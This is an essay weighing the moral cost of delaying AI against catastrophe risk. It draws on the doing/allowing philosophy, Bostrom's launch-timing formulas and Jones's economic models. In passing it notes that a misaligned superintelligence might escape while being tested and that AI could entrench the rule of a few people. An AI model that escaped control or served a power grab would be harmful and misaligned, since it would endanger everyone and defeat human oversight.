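Most people think it is worse to cause a harm than to allow one. The philosopher Adam Hosein discusses a classic case in *Doing, Allowing, and the State*, in which five people are drowning and you can reach them in time only by driving over a man who has fallen in the road and broken his leg. Driving over him seems wrong, even though it would save five people and kill only one.

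Philippa Foot distinguished doing harm from allowing it by looking at the sequence of events that leads to the harm. You do harm if you start the sequence or keep it going when it would have stopped. You allow harm if you fail to stop the sequence, or if you remove something that would have stopped it, which Foot called enabling. Regulators don't start a disease, so on Foot's view even banning a cure would only allow the deaths, although many later philosophers disagree about cases like this.

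| What someone does about a cure | A similar rescue | Doing or allowing? |
|---|---|---|
| A chemist never looks for it | A good swimmer stays at home | Allowing, if anything |
| A foundation declines to fund it | A man on the shore won't lend his boat | Allowing |
| A company stops work on its own unfinished drug | A rescuer turns back halfway | Allowing, on most views |
| A government stops a company from making it | Someone holds the rescuer back | Disputed |
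| A company sells a drug that poisons people | Someone knocks a man into the water | Doing |

Allowing a death can be as bad as murder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* recounts James Rachels's story of two men who each want a young cousin dead. Smith drowns the boy in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy unconscious under the water and leaves him to drown. Most people struggle to see how Jones is any better than Smith.

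Warren Quinn replied that the distinction between doing and allowing harm concerns how good a reason someone needs, rather than how much to blame a person who has no good reason. This is a sensible way to think about regulators too. An official who blocked a cure to help a friend's company would be about as bad as a poisoner, even if the official only allowed the deaths. Officials trying to prevent accidents do have a reason, so the argument should be about whether it is good enough.

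Jeff McMahan's work on withdrawing aid helps in assessing AI companies' decisions. In *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, McMahan (1993) argues that removing aid is killing if the aid was already working and would have gone on working by itself, but letting die if the aid was still in progress and needed more from the person removing it. Suppose someone leaps from a burning building, and a firefighter sets up a net below and runs off to help elsewhere. If an enemy then pulls the net away, the enemy has killed the person. But suppose your accountant is about to mistakenly give a tenth of your income to a remote village whose people will die without it. If you phone to stop him, you let the villagers die but don't kill them.

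By this test, Anthropic kills nobody by delaying training of its next model, because it is withholding its own effort from something unfinished. Switching off an AI that a hospital already uses to diagnose emergencies would be harder to excuse. McMahan would presumably still call it letting die, since the AI works only while the company keeps running the computers, but the company might be breaking a promise that patients depend on.

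McMahan himself doubted that these distinctions could be so important. He found it hard to believe that how someone acts on one occasion could matter more than a whole life they could have saved.

### A ban as a blocked rescue

Unlike a company's choice about its own work, a ban on AI development stops people who are willing to help. Suppose a man grabs and holds the leg of a lifeguard who is swimming toward a drowning child. He didn't put the child in the water, but it would be odd to say he merely failed to help.

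Matthew Hanser calls this preventing someone from being saved, and he treats it as neither doing nor allowing harm. He thinks it is normally no worse than letting someone die, but worse if the person who takes away the resources the victim needs doesn't own them. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland argue that people should make greater sacrifices to avoid removing a protection than to avoid allowing harm, but smaller sacrifices than to avoid doing harm. A government ban that stops a company from using its own computers to look for a cure is at least close to these cases. Accelerationists are therefore right that a ban needs a better justification than a decision not to fund research.

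The comparison is much less convincing if the AI is dangerous. The lifeguard puts nobody else at risk, but if she could reach the child only by driving a truck along a crowded beach, a police officer who stopped her would not be murdering the child. People who want to ban the most powerful AI usually think it could kill a great many people, so calling them murderers assumes they are wrong about the danger.

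The cure also doesn't exist yet. American judges considered a similar argument about drugs that did exist. The Abigail Alliance, founded by the father of a student who had died of cancer at 21, wanted terminally ill patients to have access to drugs that had passed only the first phase of trials. It compared the FDA's restrictions to interfering with a rescue, which people can be sued for. In 2007 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this argument 8–2 and found no right to such drugs in American legal tradition. According to SCOTUSblog, the dissenters thought "a right to save one's life" was at stake.

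The majority stressed that nobody had shown such drugs to be safe and cited several that proved deadly in later trials. Pfizer withdrew the heart drug torcetrapib from a trial of more than 15,000 patients because those taking it were dying at a higher rate than those on a placebo. In another trial, the heart-failure drug milrinone raised deaths by 28 percent. Keeping patients from taking these drugs would have saved lives.

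Even so, an unproven drug may be a dying patient's best hope, and an uncertain rescue has some value. If the lifeguard had only a one-in-three chance of reaching the child, the man who held her back would still have done something terrible. But cures from an AI that nobody has trained yet are much more speculative than a drug in a phase 2 trial.

Another difference is that nobody can say whom a delay will kill. The people at risk are statistical lives, meaning that someone can predict how many will die but not which ones. People usually care less about statistical lives than about a particular child stuck in a well, which is hard to defend. If a factory leaks a chemical that gives fatal cancer to ten unknown people in a city of a million, its owners have killed ten people. So Andreessen is right to count patients nobody can identify yet, but he should also count the unknown people who would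 die in an AI accident.

### Blaming the disease

In an online discussion of Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, Matthew Barnett argued that pausing AI would probably cause grave harm to billions of living people by holding back medicine. He wrote that if he had cancer and someone stopped a cure from arriving in time to save him, he would think that person had harmed him, even if they preferred to call it a "foregone benefit".

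A critic answered that you can sue a factory whose pollution gave you cancer, but not a scientist who retired a year before discovering the cure or an agency that refused to fund it. Barnett replied that the scientist merely declines to help, while a government that pauses AI uses force, like someone who holds a gun to a surgeon's head. The critic agreed that the gunman harms the patient. But a surgeon who stopped operating and let the patient die would harm him too, so force can't be what separates harming someone from declining to help. A more likely explanation is that the surgeon has already taken on the patient, while nobody has yet promised anyone a cure from a future AI.

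Barnett conceded that he couldn't sue policymakers whose regulations delayed medicine, but he thought lawsuits were irrelevant and intended to fight the regulations anyway. The critic then accepted that anyone who dies has suffered a harm, but now claimed only that the disease is responsible and the regulator is not. The critic argued that people have no right to the results of scientists' work unless public money has already paid for it, and that most people, if asked what killed a sick person, will name the disease.

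This last argument would excuse too much. If a man holds back a lifeguard and a child drowns, he is responsible even though the water killed the child, because a death can have more than one cause. The critic was more persuasive about language. Saying that regulators "harm" patients suggests that the regulators need a special excuse, while saying that regulation has a "cost" leaves open whether it is justified. The critic noted that Bostrom seems careful to use "cost".

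Wording can strongly affect people's judgments. In an experiment, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described a disease expected to kill 600 people and offered a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble. When they described the certain outcome as saving 200 people, 72 percent chose it. When they described the same outcome as 400 deaths, only 22 percent did. Someone can just as easily say that a law delaying AI "kills" patients as that faster AI would "save" those same patients.

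Barnett also admitted that his case for acceleration depends largely on the risk from AI being low. This matters because it might be right to stop the surgeon by force if the operation had a good chance of killing everyone in the hospital.

### Can a government say it only allowed the deaths?

Sunstein and Vermeule (2006), in *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?*, argue that a government can't escape blame for deaths by calling its choice an omission. They start from a study that suggested each execution prevents about 18 murders. If that is true, they reason, a state without the death penalty has chosen policies under which more innocent people die. A private person can object that a duty to help everyone would take away their freedom to live their own life. A government has no private life, so it can't make that objection, and it always has some policy on murder, even if it just leaves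 the old one in place.

The evidence about executions later proved weak. In 2012 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that the research could not show whether the death penalty raises murder rates, lowers them or has no effect. But the point about governments doesn't depend on that evidence, and lawmakers who delay AI should be held accountable for the patients who die waiting.

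The same is true of lawmakers who do not regulate AI. One of Sunstein and Vermeule's examples is a regulator who refuses to adopt drug-safety or vehicle rules that would have prevented statistical deaths. Their argument therefore gives accelerationists a reason to count the people harmed by regulation, but it also gives opponents of accelerationism a reason to count those harmed by a lack of it.

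Hosein rejects the idea that doing and allowing harm are equivalent for governments. An on-duty firefighter may not run over one person to rescue five, even though protecting people is her job. Hosein compares the state to a bodyguard, who should stop people from punching his employer but also has an added reason not to punch the employer himself. A special duty to protect people strengthens both reasons, so it doesn't make harming one person to save others easier to justify. *Killing in Good Conscience* objects more broadly that Sunstein and Vermeule's reasoning would justify the state in committing any injustice that was expected to save more lives.

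These replies matter more for executions than for AI. An executioner kills a particular person on purpose, but a government doesn't deliberately kill anyone by delaying AI, which only blocks help, or by permitting it, which only lets companies create a risk. It therefore has little excuse for counting the deaths on only one side.

Hosein also discusses a case that is closer to a ban. Someone attacks you with a baseball bat and breaks your legs. You could have fended him off with a cricket bat, but another person had tied your hands. That person seems complicit in your injury. States similarly limit what citizens may do to defend themselves. Hosein argues that a state doesn't wrong its citizens if it imposes these limits fairly on everyone and they make each citizen safer.

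Drug testing can meet this condition even though some people die because of it. Suppose that without testing, each person has a 3 in 10,000 chance of dying from a bad drug. Testing removes this risk but delays good drugs, which gives each person a 2 in 10,000 chance of dying while they wait. In a country of 100 million, 20,000 people die because of the delay, but 30,000 would have died without testing. Testing lowers everyone's initial risk of death, including that of the people who later die because of the delay.

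But a terminally ill patient has little to fear from a bad drug and a lot to gain from an early one, so the rule may make her chances worse. This is a good reason for exceptions. The FDA allows some seriously ill patients to take drugs that are still in trials. Under a 2018 federal law, some patients don't need the agency's permission to take a drug that has passed phase 1, if the company agrees.

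It would be much harder to make such an exception to a ban on a dangerous AI. A patient who takes an untested drug mostly endangers herself, but a company that builds an AI it can't control may endanger everyone, including other patients. However, a ban that made people less safe overall, or that mainly protected large AI companies from competitors, would fail Hosein's condition, and patients who died because of it would have a serious complaint.

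### One standard for every delay

If blocking a cure is a form of murder, then so are many practices that accelerationists rarely attack. A patent stops other companies from making a drug cheaply. An employment contract may bar a biologist from joining a rival laboratory for a year, and a country may refuse a visa to a cancer researcher. Some of these restrictions are worth having. Patents, for example, give companies a reason to develop drugs. Anyone who defends patents this way accepts that a rule that blocks some cures can be justified if it does enough good, and supporters of AI safety tests can make the same argument.

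If failing to help were also murder, almost everyone would be guilty of it. Andreessen's firm has raised billions of dollars to invest in cryptocurrency, money that could have paid for clinical trials. It would be silly to call that murder, or to accuse a foundation of murder because it declines to fund an AI laboratory.

Deaths from reckless speed should count at least as heavily as deaths from delay, because a company that releases a harmful product causes harm. Suppose that releasing a medical AI a year early would save 1,000 patients but kill 300 others through errors that testing would have caught. If all deaths count equally, the early release is better by 700 lives. If causing a death counts twice as much as failing to prevent one, the advantage falls to the equivalent of 400 lives, and it disappears if causing a death counts more than 3.3 times as much. People who refuse to run over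 one man to save five must count causing a death at least five times as much. That ratio may be too strict for the medical AI, because patients could agree to the risk and the man in the road did not.

Companies also have a special responsibility for dangers they have already created. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a woman who has poisoned a teapot but can still warn the person who will drink from it. If she has to choose between warning him and saving five strangers from drowning, it seems she must warn him. Her duty may be unusually strong because she meant to kill him. Still, a company that finds a deadly flaw in a model it has released should probably fix the flaw before it resumes looking for cures, even if the cures would save more people.

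In many American states, someone who fires a gun into an occupied house and kills a person inside can be guilty of murder without having aimed at anyone. If an executive released an AI to beat a rival, knowing it had a substantial chance of killing people, and it did kill people, the phrase "a form of murder" would fit that decision much better than it fits a vote for two years of testing.

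## Weighing delay against catastrophe for people alive today

Barnett's case for faster AI depends largely on the risk from AI being low. In the paper Barnett was discussing, Bostrom works out the best time to launch superintelligence and suggests that even a high risk may be worth taking if only the people alive today count. This surprised many readers, because Bostrom became famous partly for work like "Astronomical Waste" (2003), which put the safety of future generations ahead of speed.

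### Surgery or Russian roulette

People who want to stop AI development sometimes compare it to Russian roulette, in which the player takes a 1-in-6 chance of death for nothing. Bostrom prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering an operation. The operation may kill the patient now, but without it the disease will kill them later. He points out that everyone alive today will also die unless something changes.

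In his simplest model, humanity launches superintelligence now or never. The launch either kills everyone at once or leads to medicine that reverses aging, so that people live another 1,400 years on average instead of 40. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, launching gives people a longer life on average when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below 97.1 percent. At a 90 percent risk, for example, a one-in-ten chance of living another 1,400 years gives an average of 140 more years, which is still more than a certain 40.

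If superintelligence cured many diseases but didn't stop aging, and people could expect 60 more years instead of 1,400, the highest tolerable risk would fall to 33.3 percent. It would be 66.7 percent if life after the launch were also twice as good. Most of the tolerance for risk therefore depends on people living 1,400 more years, though nobody has yet reversed aging in a person.

The analogy is also a little unfair to people who want to wait. Bostrom's heart patient has only months to live, while the average person has decades. A patient with decades left might sensibly wait for a better surgeon, so the useful question is when to operate.

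### How long to wait for a safer launch

Bostrom's timing model weighs two effects of waiting. Safety research makes the launch less dangerous, but some people die before it happens. The model uses these quantities:

- *p*₀ is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone.
- *g* is the fraction by which safety research reduces that risk each year.
- *r* = −ln(1 − *g*) is the same rate of progress in continuous form, so the risk after *t* years is *p*₀e^(−*rt*).
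- *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, 1/40 or 0.025.
- *m*₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or about 0.0007.

A person's expected remaining years, if the launch happens after *t* years, are

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)) × 1/*m*₁

The first term is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of surviving until the launch by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. The best wait, *t*\*, is the point where waiting slightly longer no longer helps:

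*t*\* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, launching immediately is best. Put another way, the best time to launch is once the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). The results below are for a starting risk of 20 percent.

| Safety progress per year | Risk at which to launch | Best wait from 20 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 69 percent | None |
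| 10 percent | 18.6 percent | 8.1 months |
| 50 percent | 3.4 percent | 2.6 years |

With progress of 1 percent a year, a whole year of waiting lowers the risk only from 20 to 19.8 percent, while 2.5 percent of people die in the meantime. With progress of 50 percent, the same year halves the risk. Very fast progress also keeps the wait short, because researchers soon finish most of the work. The long waits come from high initial risks combined with slow progress. At an initial risk of 95 percent and progress of 1 percent a year, the formula gives 31.4 years. (The version of the paper posted online prints 14.3 years for this case, apparently copied from the case next to it.)

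The answer therefore depends heavily on *g*, which nobody knows. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, notes that no one has measured how much protection safety research provides. Gan models an AI company that first uses all its computers for safety research and then develops its models as originally planned. The late start is less of a setback than one might expect because the company's computing power quadruples every year. After a year, development that would have needed half its computers needs only an eighth, so many of the others can keep working on safety.

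In Gan's example, this plan reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 8 percent. No advance in AI arrives more than a year late, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. But the example relies on forecasters' judgments, which imply that a company using all its computers for safety could halve the danger every 2.9 months. If safety research is much less productive than that, a year's delay reduces the danger far less.

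The formula also overstates the number of people who die during a short delay by a factor of more than three, though this problem is easier to fix. Bostrom converts an average of 40 remaining years into a constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year, which implies about 205 million deaths a year. The actual number is about 62 million, or about 0.76 percent of the world's people, because most people alive today are young or middle-aged and will probably die decades from now.

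If *m*₀ is 0.76 percent, the 8.1-month wait becomes about 11 years. The true wait is probably a bit shorter, since death rates among people alive now will rise as they age. The 2.6-year wait becomes about 4.4 years, and with progress of 1 percent, launching immediately is still best. The paper's short waits therefore come partly from a simplification about when people die.

### The same risk, different answers

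Some experts think the risk is much higher than 20 percent. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 percent. If Irving is right and safety improves by only 1 percent a year, the best choice in Bostrom's model changes each time Bostrom adds an assumption about what people value.

| Assumption added at each step | Best choice |
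|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | Launch now |
| A 3 percent yearly discount rate | Wait 29.1 years |
| Life after the launch is twice as good | Launch now |
| Each added year of life matters less than the one before | Wait 4.4 years |

Discounting makes a large difference because most of the 1,400 years are far away. At a 3 percent discount rate, the 1,400 years count as only about 33, while the 40 years people expect without superintelligence count as 18. An immediate launch is then worth half of 33, or about 16, which is worse than never launching. Waiting 29.1 years is best, but it's worth only 18.6 discounted years, barely more than the 18.2 from never launching.

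If life after the launch is twice as good, the 33 discounted years count as 65. Half of 65 is much more than 18, so launching now is again best.

Most people wouldn't risk immediate death on a coin toss for the chance to double their remaining life. The last step accounts for this caution with a mild curve that Bostrom takes from research on how people value years of life. The resulting 4.4-year wait lowers the risk only from 50 percent to 47.9 percent.

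These steps reflect different preferences, all held by reasonable people, and add no information about AI. Cowen refuses to discount the future for the sake of later generations, but when only people alive today count, refusing to discount favors the earliest launch. Bostrom himself recommends "not fixating too much" on the specific numbers, which is good advice but leaves little support for any particular launch date.

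### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom is more confident about when a pause would be most useful. Researchers now have to guess what a superintelligence will be like. Once they have one, they can study it directly, run it under tight restrictions and use it to help with safety research. He therefore expects safety to improve quickly for the first few months, then more slowly as researchers run out of easy problems. His slogan for this strategy is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach superintelligence quickly and then pause before putting it to wide use.

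In one of his scenarios, superintelligence is five years away, and safety research reduces the risk by 5 percent a year until then. Once it arrives, the yearly reduction is 70 percent for the first 3.6 months, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for five more years and 2 percent from then on. A risk that starts at 20 percent falls to 15.5 percent by the time the system arrives. The best pause lasts 9.4 months and cuts the risk to 9.4 percent. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the best pause lasts 1.3 years and cuts it from 38.7 percent to 20.2 percent.

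The model also supports the "swift" half of the slogan. In the 20 percent case, if developers could build the system immediately, they should do so and then pause for 1.3 years before launching it. They would launch 4.5 years sooner than in the original plan, with a risk of 10.5 percent instead of 9.4 percent. Accelerationists and many patients could happily accept that trade.

But this version of the model leaves out the danger of having the system at all. In Bostrom's calculation, the AI can kill everyone only when people launch it. A superintelligence with the wrong goals might escape while researchers were testing it. Gan separates the danger of training a stronger model from the danger of operating one that already exists, and a pause in development removes only the first. Commercial pressure would also be strongest when a company had a finished system and its rivals were a few months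 behind.

The length of the pause should depend on what the researchers find. Bostrom's model includes safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its current risk, so a system with an 80 percent chance of killing everyone fails four times out of five. The developers do not know at first whether the risk is 1 percent, 99 percent or something in between. In the five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2 to 17.3 percent. That is still slightly above the one-in-six risk of death in Russian roulette, though the potential reward is much greater. In other scenarios, testing allows an earlier launch.

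Medical progress that doesn't depend on superintelligence would make waiting less deadly. If new treatments lowered everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old before superintelligence was launched, the best pause in the 50 percent case would grow from 1.3 to 6.3 years. People who fear superintelligence therefore have a strong reason to support longevity research and specialized medical AI.

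### Priority for the old and the sick

People of different ages should prefer different launch dates. If safety improves by 10 percent a year, the formula implies that a person with a 10 percent chance of dying each year, typical at about 85, should want a launch once the risk of catastrophe falls to 48 percent. A person with a 1 percent chance of dying each year, typical at about 60, should wait until the risk of catastrophe falls to 8 percent, and a healthy 20-year-old has almost no reason to hurry.

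Bostrom argues that policy might favor people who have reason to want AI sooner. Many philosophers are prioritarians, who think a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is badly off. People who are old, sick or poor generally have less to lose from gambling on AI and more to gain, and those near death can't wait for better odds. Giving their interests extra weight would therefore bring the launch forward.

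One might answer that an 85-year-old has already had a long life, unlike a child. Bostrom considers the view that a life is like a cup that is full at about 70, so further years add little. If this were right, the best launch date would be much later, because launching sooner would risk a great loss to the young for very little benefit to the old.

He rejects it because he thinks people confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds clearly wanted more life, since they would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

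This is a good argument for curing old people, but it doesn't fully justify risking the lives of children to do it. A failed launch would take most of a normal life from a five-year-old and only a few years from an 85-year-old. Many grandparents would refuse the bet for that reason. Bostrom replies that young people also want their parents and grandparents to live, so he expects the two concerns to roughly cancel out.

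### How much risk is wealth worth?

Besides longer life, accelerationists such as Andreessen and Tan promise abundance. *The A.I. Dilemma*, by the economist Charles Jones (2023; journal version 2024), studies how much danger people should accept in exchange for wealth. In its simple model, AI makes the economy grow by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of ending humanity, and society decides how many years to use it.

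Jones compares growth with the risk of catastrophe by measuring the value of life in terms of consumption, meaning what people spend on goods and services. American policymakers' valuations imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what the average American consumes in a year. A 1 percent risk of catastrophe is therefore equivalent to losing 6 percent of a year's consumption. If AI raises consumption by 10 percent, using it is worthwhile. At a 2 percent risk, the equivalent loss would be 12 percent, and society should stop using it at once.

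As people get richer, they have more to lose and need extra money less. The model therefore has a stopping point:

*v*(*c*\*) = *g*/δ

Here *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life divided by yearly consumption *c*, *c*\* is the level of consumption at which society should stop using the AI, *g* is now the growth rate, and δ (delta) is the yearly risk of extinction. With growth of 10 percent and a risk of 1 percent, society should use the AI until *v* rises from 6 to 10.

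How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists call the curvature of utility and measure with a number, γ (gamma). When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. Society should then use the AI for 40 years, until people are 55 times as rich, and accept a 1-in-3 chance of extinction. When γ is 2, it should stop after 4.5 years, with people 57 percent richer, and accept a 4 percent risk. When γ is 3, the acceptable risk is about 2 percent.

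Jones's model justifies so little risk at higher values of γ because wellbeing has a ceiling. With γ at 2, an average American today has a wellbeing of 6 on a scale where death is 0 and infinite wealth is 7. Even infinite wealth would therefore justify at most a 1-in-7 chance of extinction. Poor people are further from the ceiling, so they might reasonably accept more risk than rich people, which fits Bostrom's point about the badly off.

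Jones finds that if AI also lowers death rates, people may reasonably accept large existential risks even when γ is 2 or more. This is because another car adds very little to a billionaire's life, but another healthy year adds a whole year of everything they enjoy. For example, if AI doubled everyone's remaining life from 40 to 80 years and changed nothing else, a person who didn't discount the future could accept a risk of up to 50 percent. The prospect of cures therefore gives accelerationists a much stronger argument for accepting a serious risk of extinction than abundance alone does.

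The models are easy to get wrong. Tom Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs* extended Jones's work to cases where society can pause. In August 2025 he corrected an error in the code, which had not checked every possibility when searching for the best pause. After the correction, pausing was the best option in some cases where the earlier results had not favored it.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the $10 million at which American policymakers value a life. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the United States produces per person in a year. He finds that spending at least 1 percent of national income a year on reducing AI risk makes sense in most of his scenarios, even if future generations count for nothing. For comparison, he estimates that the United States gave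 up about 4 percent of its income during the Covid pandemic to fight a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent.

One percent of American national income is roughly $300 billion a year. Nobody knows how much safety that would buy, but the benefit could be large. In Bostrom's formula, if the initial risk is 20 percent, raising safety progress from 10 to 50 percent a year reduces the risk at the best launch date from 18.6 to 3.4 percent. People who care about both helping patients and avoiding catastrophe should want faster safety progress at least as much as a change in the launch date.

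### What the bet leaves out

The surgery analogy raises the question of consent, since surgeons normally ask the patient first. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom doesn't mention consent at all, which he thinks suggests "a shockingly elitist mindset". Häggström admits that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks instead for the support of a solid majority of the world's population.

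A defender of the bet could fairly answer that nobody asked dying patients whether they agreed to a delay either, but medicine treats acting without consent differently from waiting without it. If a patient hasn't agreed to a risky operation, the surgeon usually doesn't operate, even when it would probably help. Doctors make exceptions for unconscious patients in an emergency, but most people alive today are able to answer. A world vote is hardly practical, and small children couldn't vote in one. Governments could still ask their own citizens before allowing a launch, though none has promised to.

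Häggström also thinks most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He criticizes the paper for recommending an immediate launch in some cases where the risk is 95 percent, but it does so only where safety research achieves nothing. With safety progress of just 0.1 percent a year, the recommended wait in the same table is 16.9 years.

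Others who discussed the paper online pointed out that besides long, pleasant lives, people want their children to be happy and the world to continue after them. Bostrom's reply about relatives doesn't address the wish for the world to continue, because a grandmother's family lives on when she dies of cancer, whereas extinction would kill them all.

Caring about humanity's survival lowers the risk a person should accept, but by less if AI offers a much longer life. Suppose a person values humanity's survival as much as 40 more years of their own life. If superintelligence would give them 60 years instead of 40, this concern lowers the highest risk they should accept from 33.3 to 20 percent. If superintelligence would give them 1,400 years, the limit falls only from 97.1 to 94.4 percent. People who find even 20 percent outrageous must care about humanity far more than this, or doubt that they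 would value the extra centuries very much.

Bostrom notes that the risk can also be read as the expected share of the population that a launch kills. In the simplest model, a 97 percent chance that everyone dies is therefore no worse than a certainty that 97 percent of people die. By that measure, killing about 8 billion people so that the remaining 3 percent could live for 1,400 years would be an improvement, because the average would be 42 years per person (0.03 × 1,400), slightly more than the 40 they would otherwise have. Adding the diminishing returns that Bostrom uses would lower the highest acceptable share of deaths only to about 93 percent.

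A supporter could reply that everyone would have the same chance of surviving, so the policy wouldn't sacrifice one group for another. This helps a little if people have agreed to the lottery. Without their agreement, the policy would be the largest mass killing in history, and an equal chance of being a victim would not excuse it. Anyone who rejects this policy has a reason not to judge policies only by adding up years of life, even if they accept that measure when the risks are small.

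Some outcomes may also be worse than death. Several readers worried that a few powerful people could give a superintelligence their own goals and rule everyone else forever. The simplest model includes only immediate death and a long, good life. If some launches led to centuries of servitude, the long lifespan that makes the bet attractive would make those launches worse. But Bostrom notes that an AI with the wrong goals might not kill everybody, which would make the bet better.

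Bostrom says his paper does not support a particular policy, because it considers only people alive now and treats the launch date as if one person could set it. In the online discussion, he said he sees the person-affecting view as one part of a more complicated ethics, and thinks philosophers should be free to study the parts separately. He added that governments spend much more on their current citizens than on people in the distant future.

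Häggström considers this a way for Bostrom to avoid responsibility for what he chose to publish. He fears that defenders can retreat to the modest claim that the sums are correct, while politicians and AI executives hear that they should hurry. The criticism is a bit harsh, because the paper's title refers to "existing people", and its opening pages and conclusion state the restriction. But the surgery analogy and the slogan about the harbor are easy to quote without that restriction.

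### How a pause can backfire

Even if a delay would be good in theory, trying to bring one about could go badly. Bostrom lists 14 ways this could happen. A pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people unwilling to try again. People whose warnings are ignored may lose credibility if no disaster follows. Campaigning may provoke the industry to play down the risks and cut safety researchers' influence, or it may turn some activists violent and make calm policy impossible.

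Other dangers come from badly designed rules. Companies might fill out forms instead of making their systems safer. Development could move to secret projects or less careful countries, and an exemption for national security could shift it to the military. Talk of a pause might intensify competition between countries by reminding them how important AI is. If they signed a treaty, some might cheat, and accusations of cheating could start a conflict. Preventing all this might require so much surveillance that the world became more totalitarian.

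A pause could also make the eventual launch more dangerous. If chips and algorithms kept improving in the meantime, AI could advance explosively when the pause ended, and society would have had less practice with weaker systems. Meanwhile, people would remain exposed to existing dangers that better AI might have reduced. An economic slump could make people more hostile to one another. The pause could also turn into a permanent ban.

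Bostrom gives no probabilities for any of these, and most are arguments for designing a pause carefully. He is least worried about a leading company using its head start to take extra precautions, which requires no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. A government moratorium can last longer but might do more harm, and an international ban could last longest.

*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a version of the company pause that avoids several items on the list. A leading laboratory would stop trying to make its models more capable, move its staff to safety research and products, and start training again if other companies didn't follow. Such a pause would need no surveillance and would be unlikely to become permanent by accident. The weak point, as Irving acknowledges, is that the laboratory would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its example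 was influencing others, and companies rarely act on such evidence.

The fear of a permanent pause has become more prominent as pauses have become more likely. Barnett raised it earlier in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, where he compared AI to human cloning and heritable changes to human genes. Countries banned both, and it isn't clear that they will ever lift the bans.

*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, November 30, 2026) gives an economic reason for the same worry. wolajacy argues that AI advances because chips improve and investors keep spending more. This spending relies on momentum and investors scare easily, so a pause would probably cause an "AI winter", a long period of little funding, and the boom would be hard to restart. wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate existential risk, because "if no one builds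 it, everyone dies".

Grace (2026) had argued the opposite three weeks earlier in *Live disagreements with people around me*. She thinks society is unlikely to forget about something so valuable. She compares the worry about stopping AI too much to that of a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She thinks this danger is tiny compared with the danger of failing to stop AI.

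Grace is probably right that a pause would not last forever. Human cloning offers most people nothing, while a cure for aging would have billions of potential customers. By wolajacy's own account, chips would also keep improving during an AI winter. If the computing power a dollar buys doubled every two or three years, it would rise a thousandfold in 20 to 30 years, and building superintelligence would take much less investment than it would now.

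But an 80-year-old would almost certainly die before a 30-year pause ended, so Grace's reply offers her very little. Bostrom adds that the people in charge could keep extending a delay if they were always healthy enough to prefer waiting a bit longer.

In his simplest model, even a small chance that a pause becomes permanent can outweigh its benefits. Suppose a short pause would cut the risk of extinction from 20 to 10 percent. Ignoring deaths during the pause, this raises the average remaining life from 1,120 years to 1,260. But if the chance that the pause becomes permanent exceeds about 11 percent, the pause makes people alive today worse off on average. With a 3 percent discount rate, the threshold rises to 29 percent. A law that expires unless legislators renew it would make a permanent pause less likely, because anyone who wanted to extend the pause would have to argue for it again.

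## How the cost of delay looks when future generations count

In Bostrom's 2026 model, which counts only people alive today, launching superintelligence early is sometimes the better choice even when the risk is high. If future generations count too, delay does far more harm because it reduces the number of people who will ever live, but the harm from extinction increases by much more. Bostrom compared the two harms in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which people on both sides of the AI debate still argue over.

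### Ten trillion lives a second

Bostrom's paper opens with an argument that would appeal to accelerationists. He writes that "suns are illuminating and heating empty rooms", and that an advanced civilization could use the wasted energy to support people with good lives. The longer humanity takes to settle space, the fewer of these people there will be.

To estimate how many people could live, Bostrom considers only the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and assumes it contains 10^13 (ten trillion) stars. His cautious estimate is 10 billion people around an average star. His other estimate assumes that people could live as computer simulations. A computer powered by a whole star might perform 10^42 operations a second, and he thinks simulating a human brain takes at most about 10^17, so each star could support 10^25 people.

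| | Biological people | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Around each star | 10^10 | 10^25 |
| In the supercluster | 10^23 | 10^38 |
| Lives lost per century of delay | 10^23 | 10^38 |
| Lives lost per second of delay | 3 × 10^13 | 3 × 10^28 |

The last two rows assume that a life lasts a century. Bostrom rounds the figures per second to 10^13 and 10^29. Nobody knows how to build the computer that the larger estimate assumes, but even by the cautious estimate, one second of delay loses over 200 times as many lives as the number of people who have ever lived.

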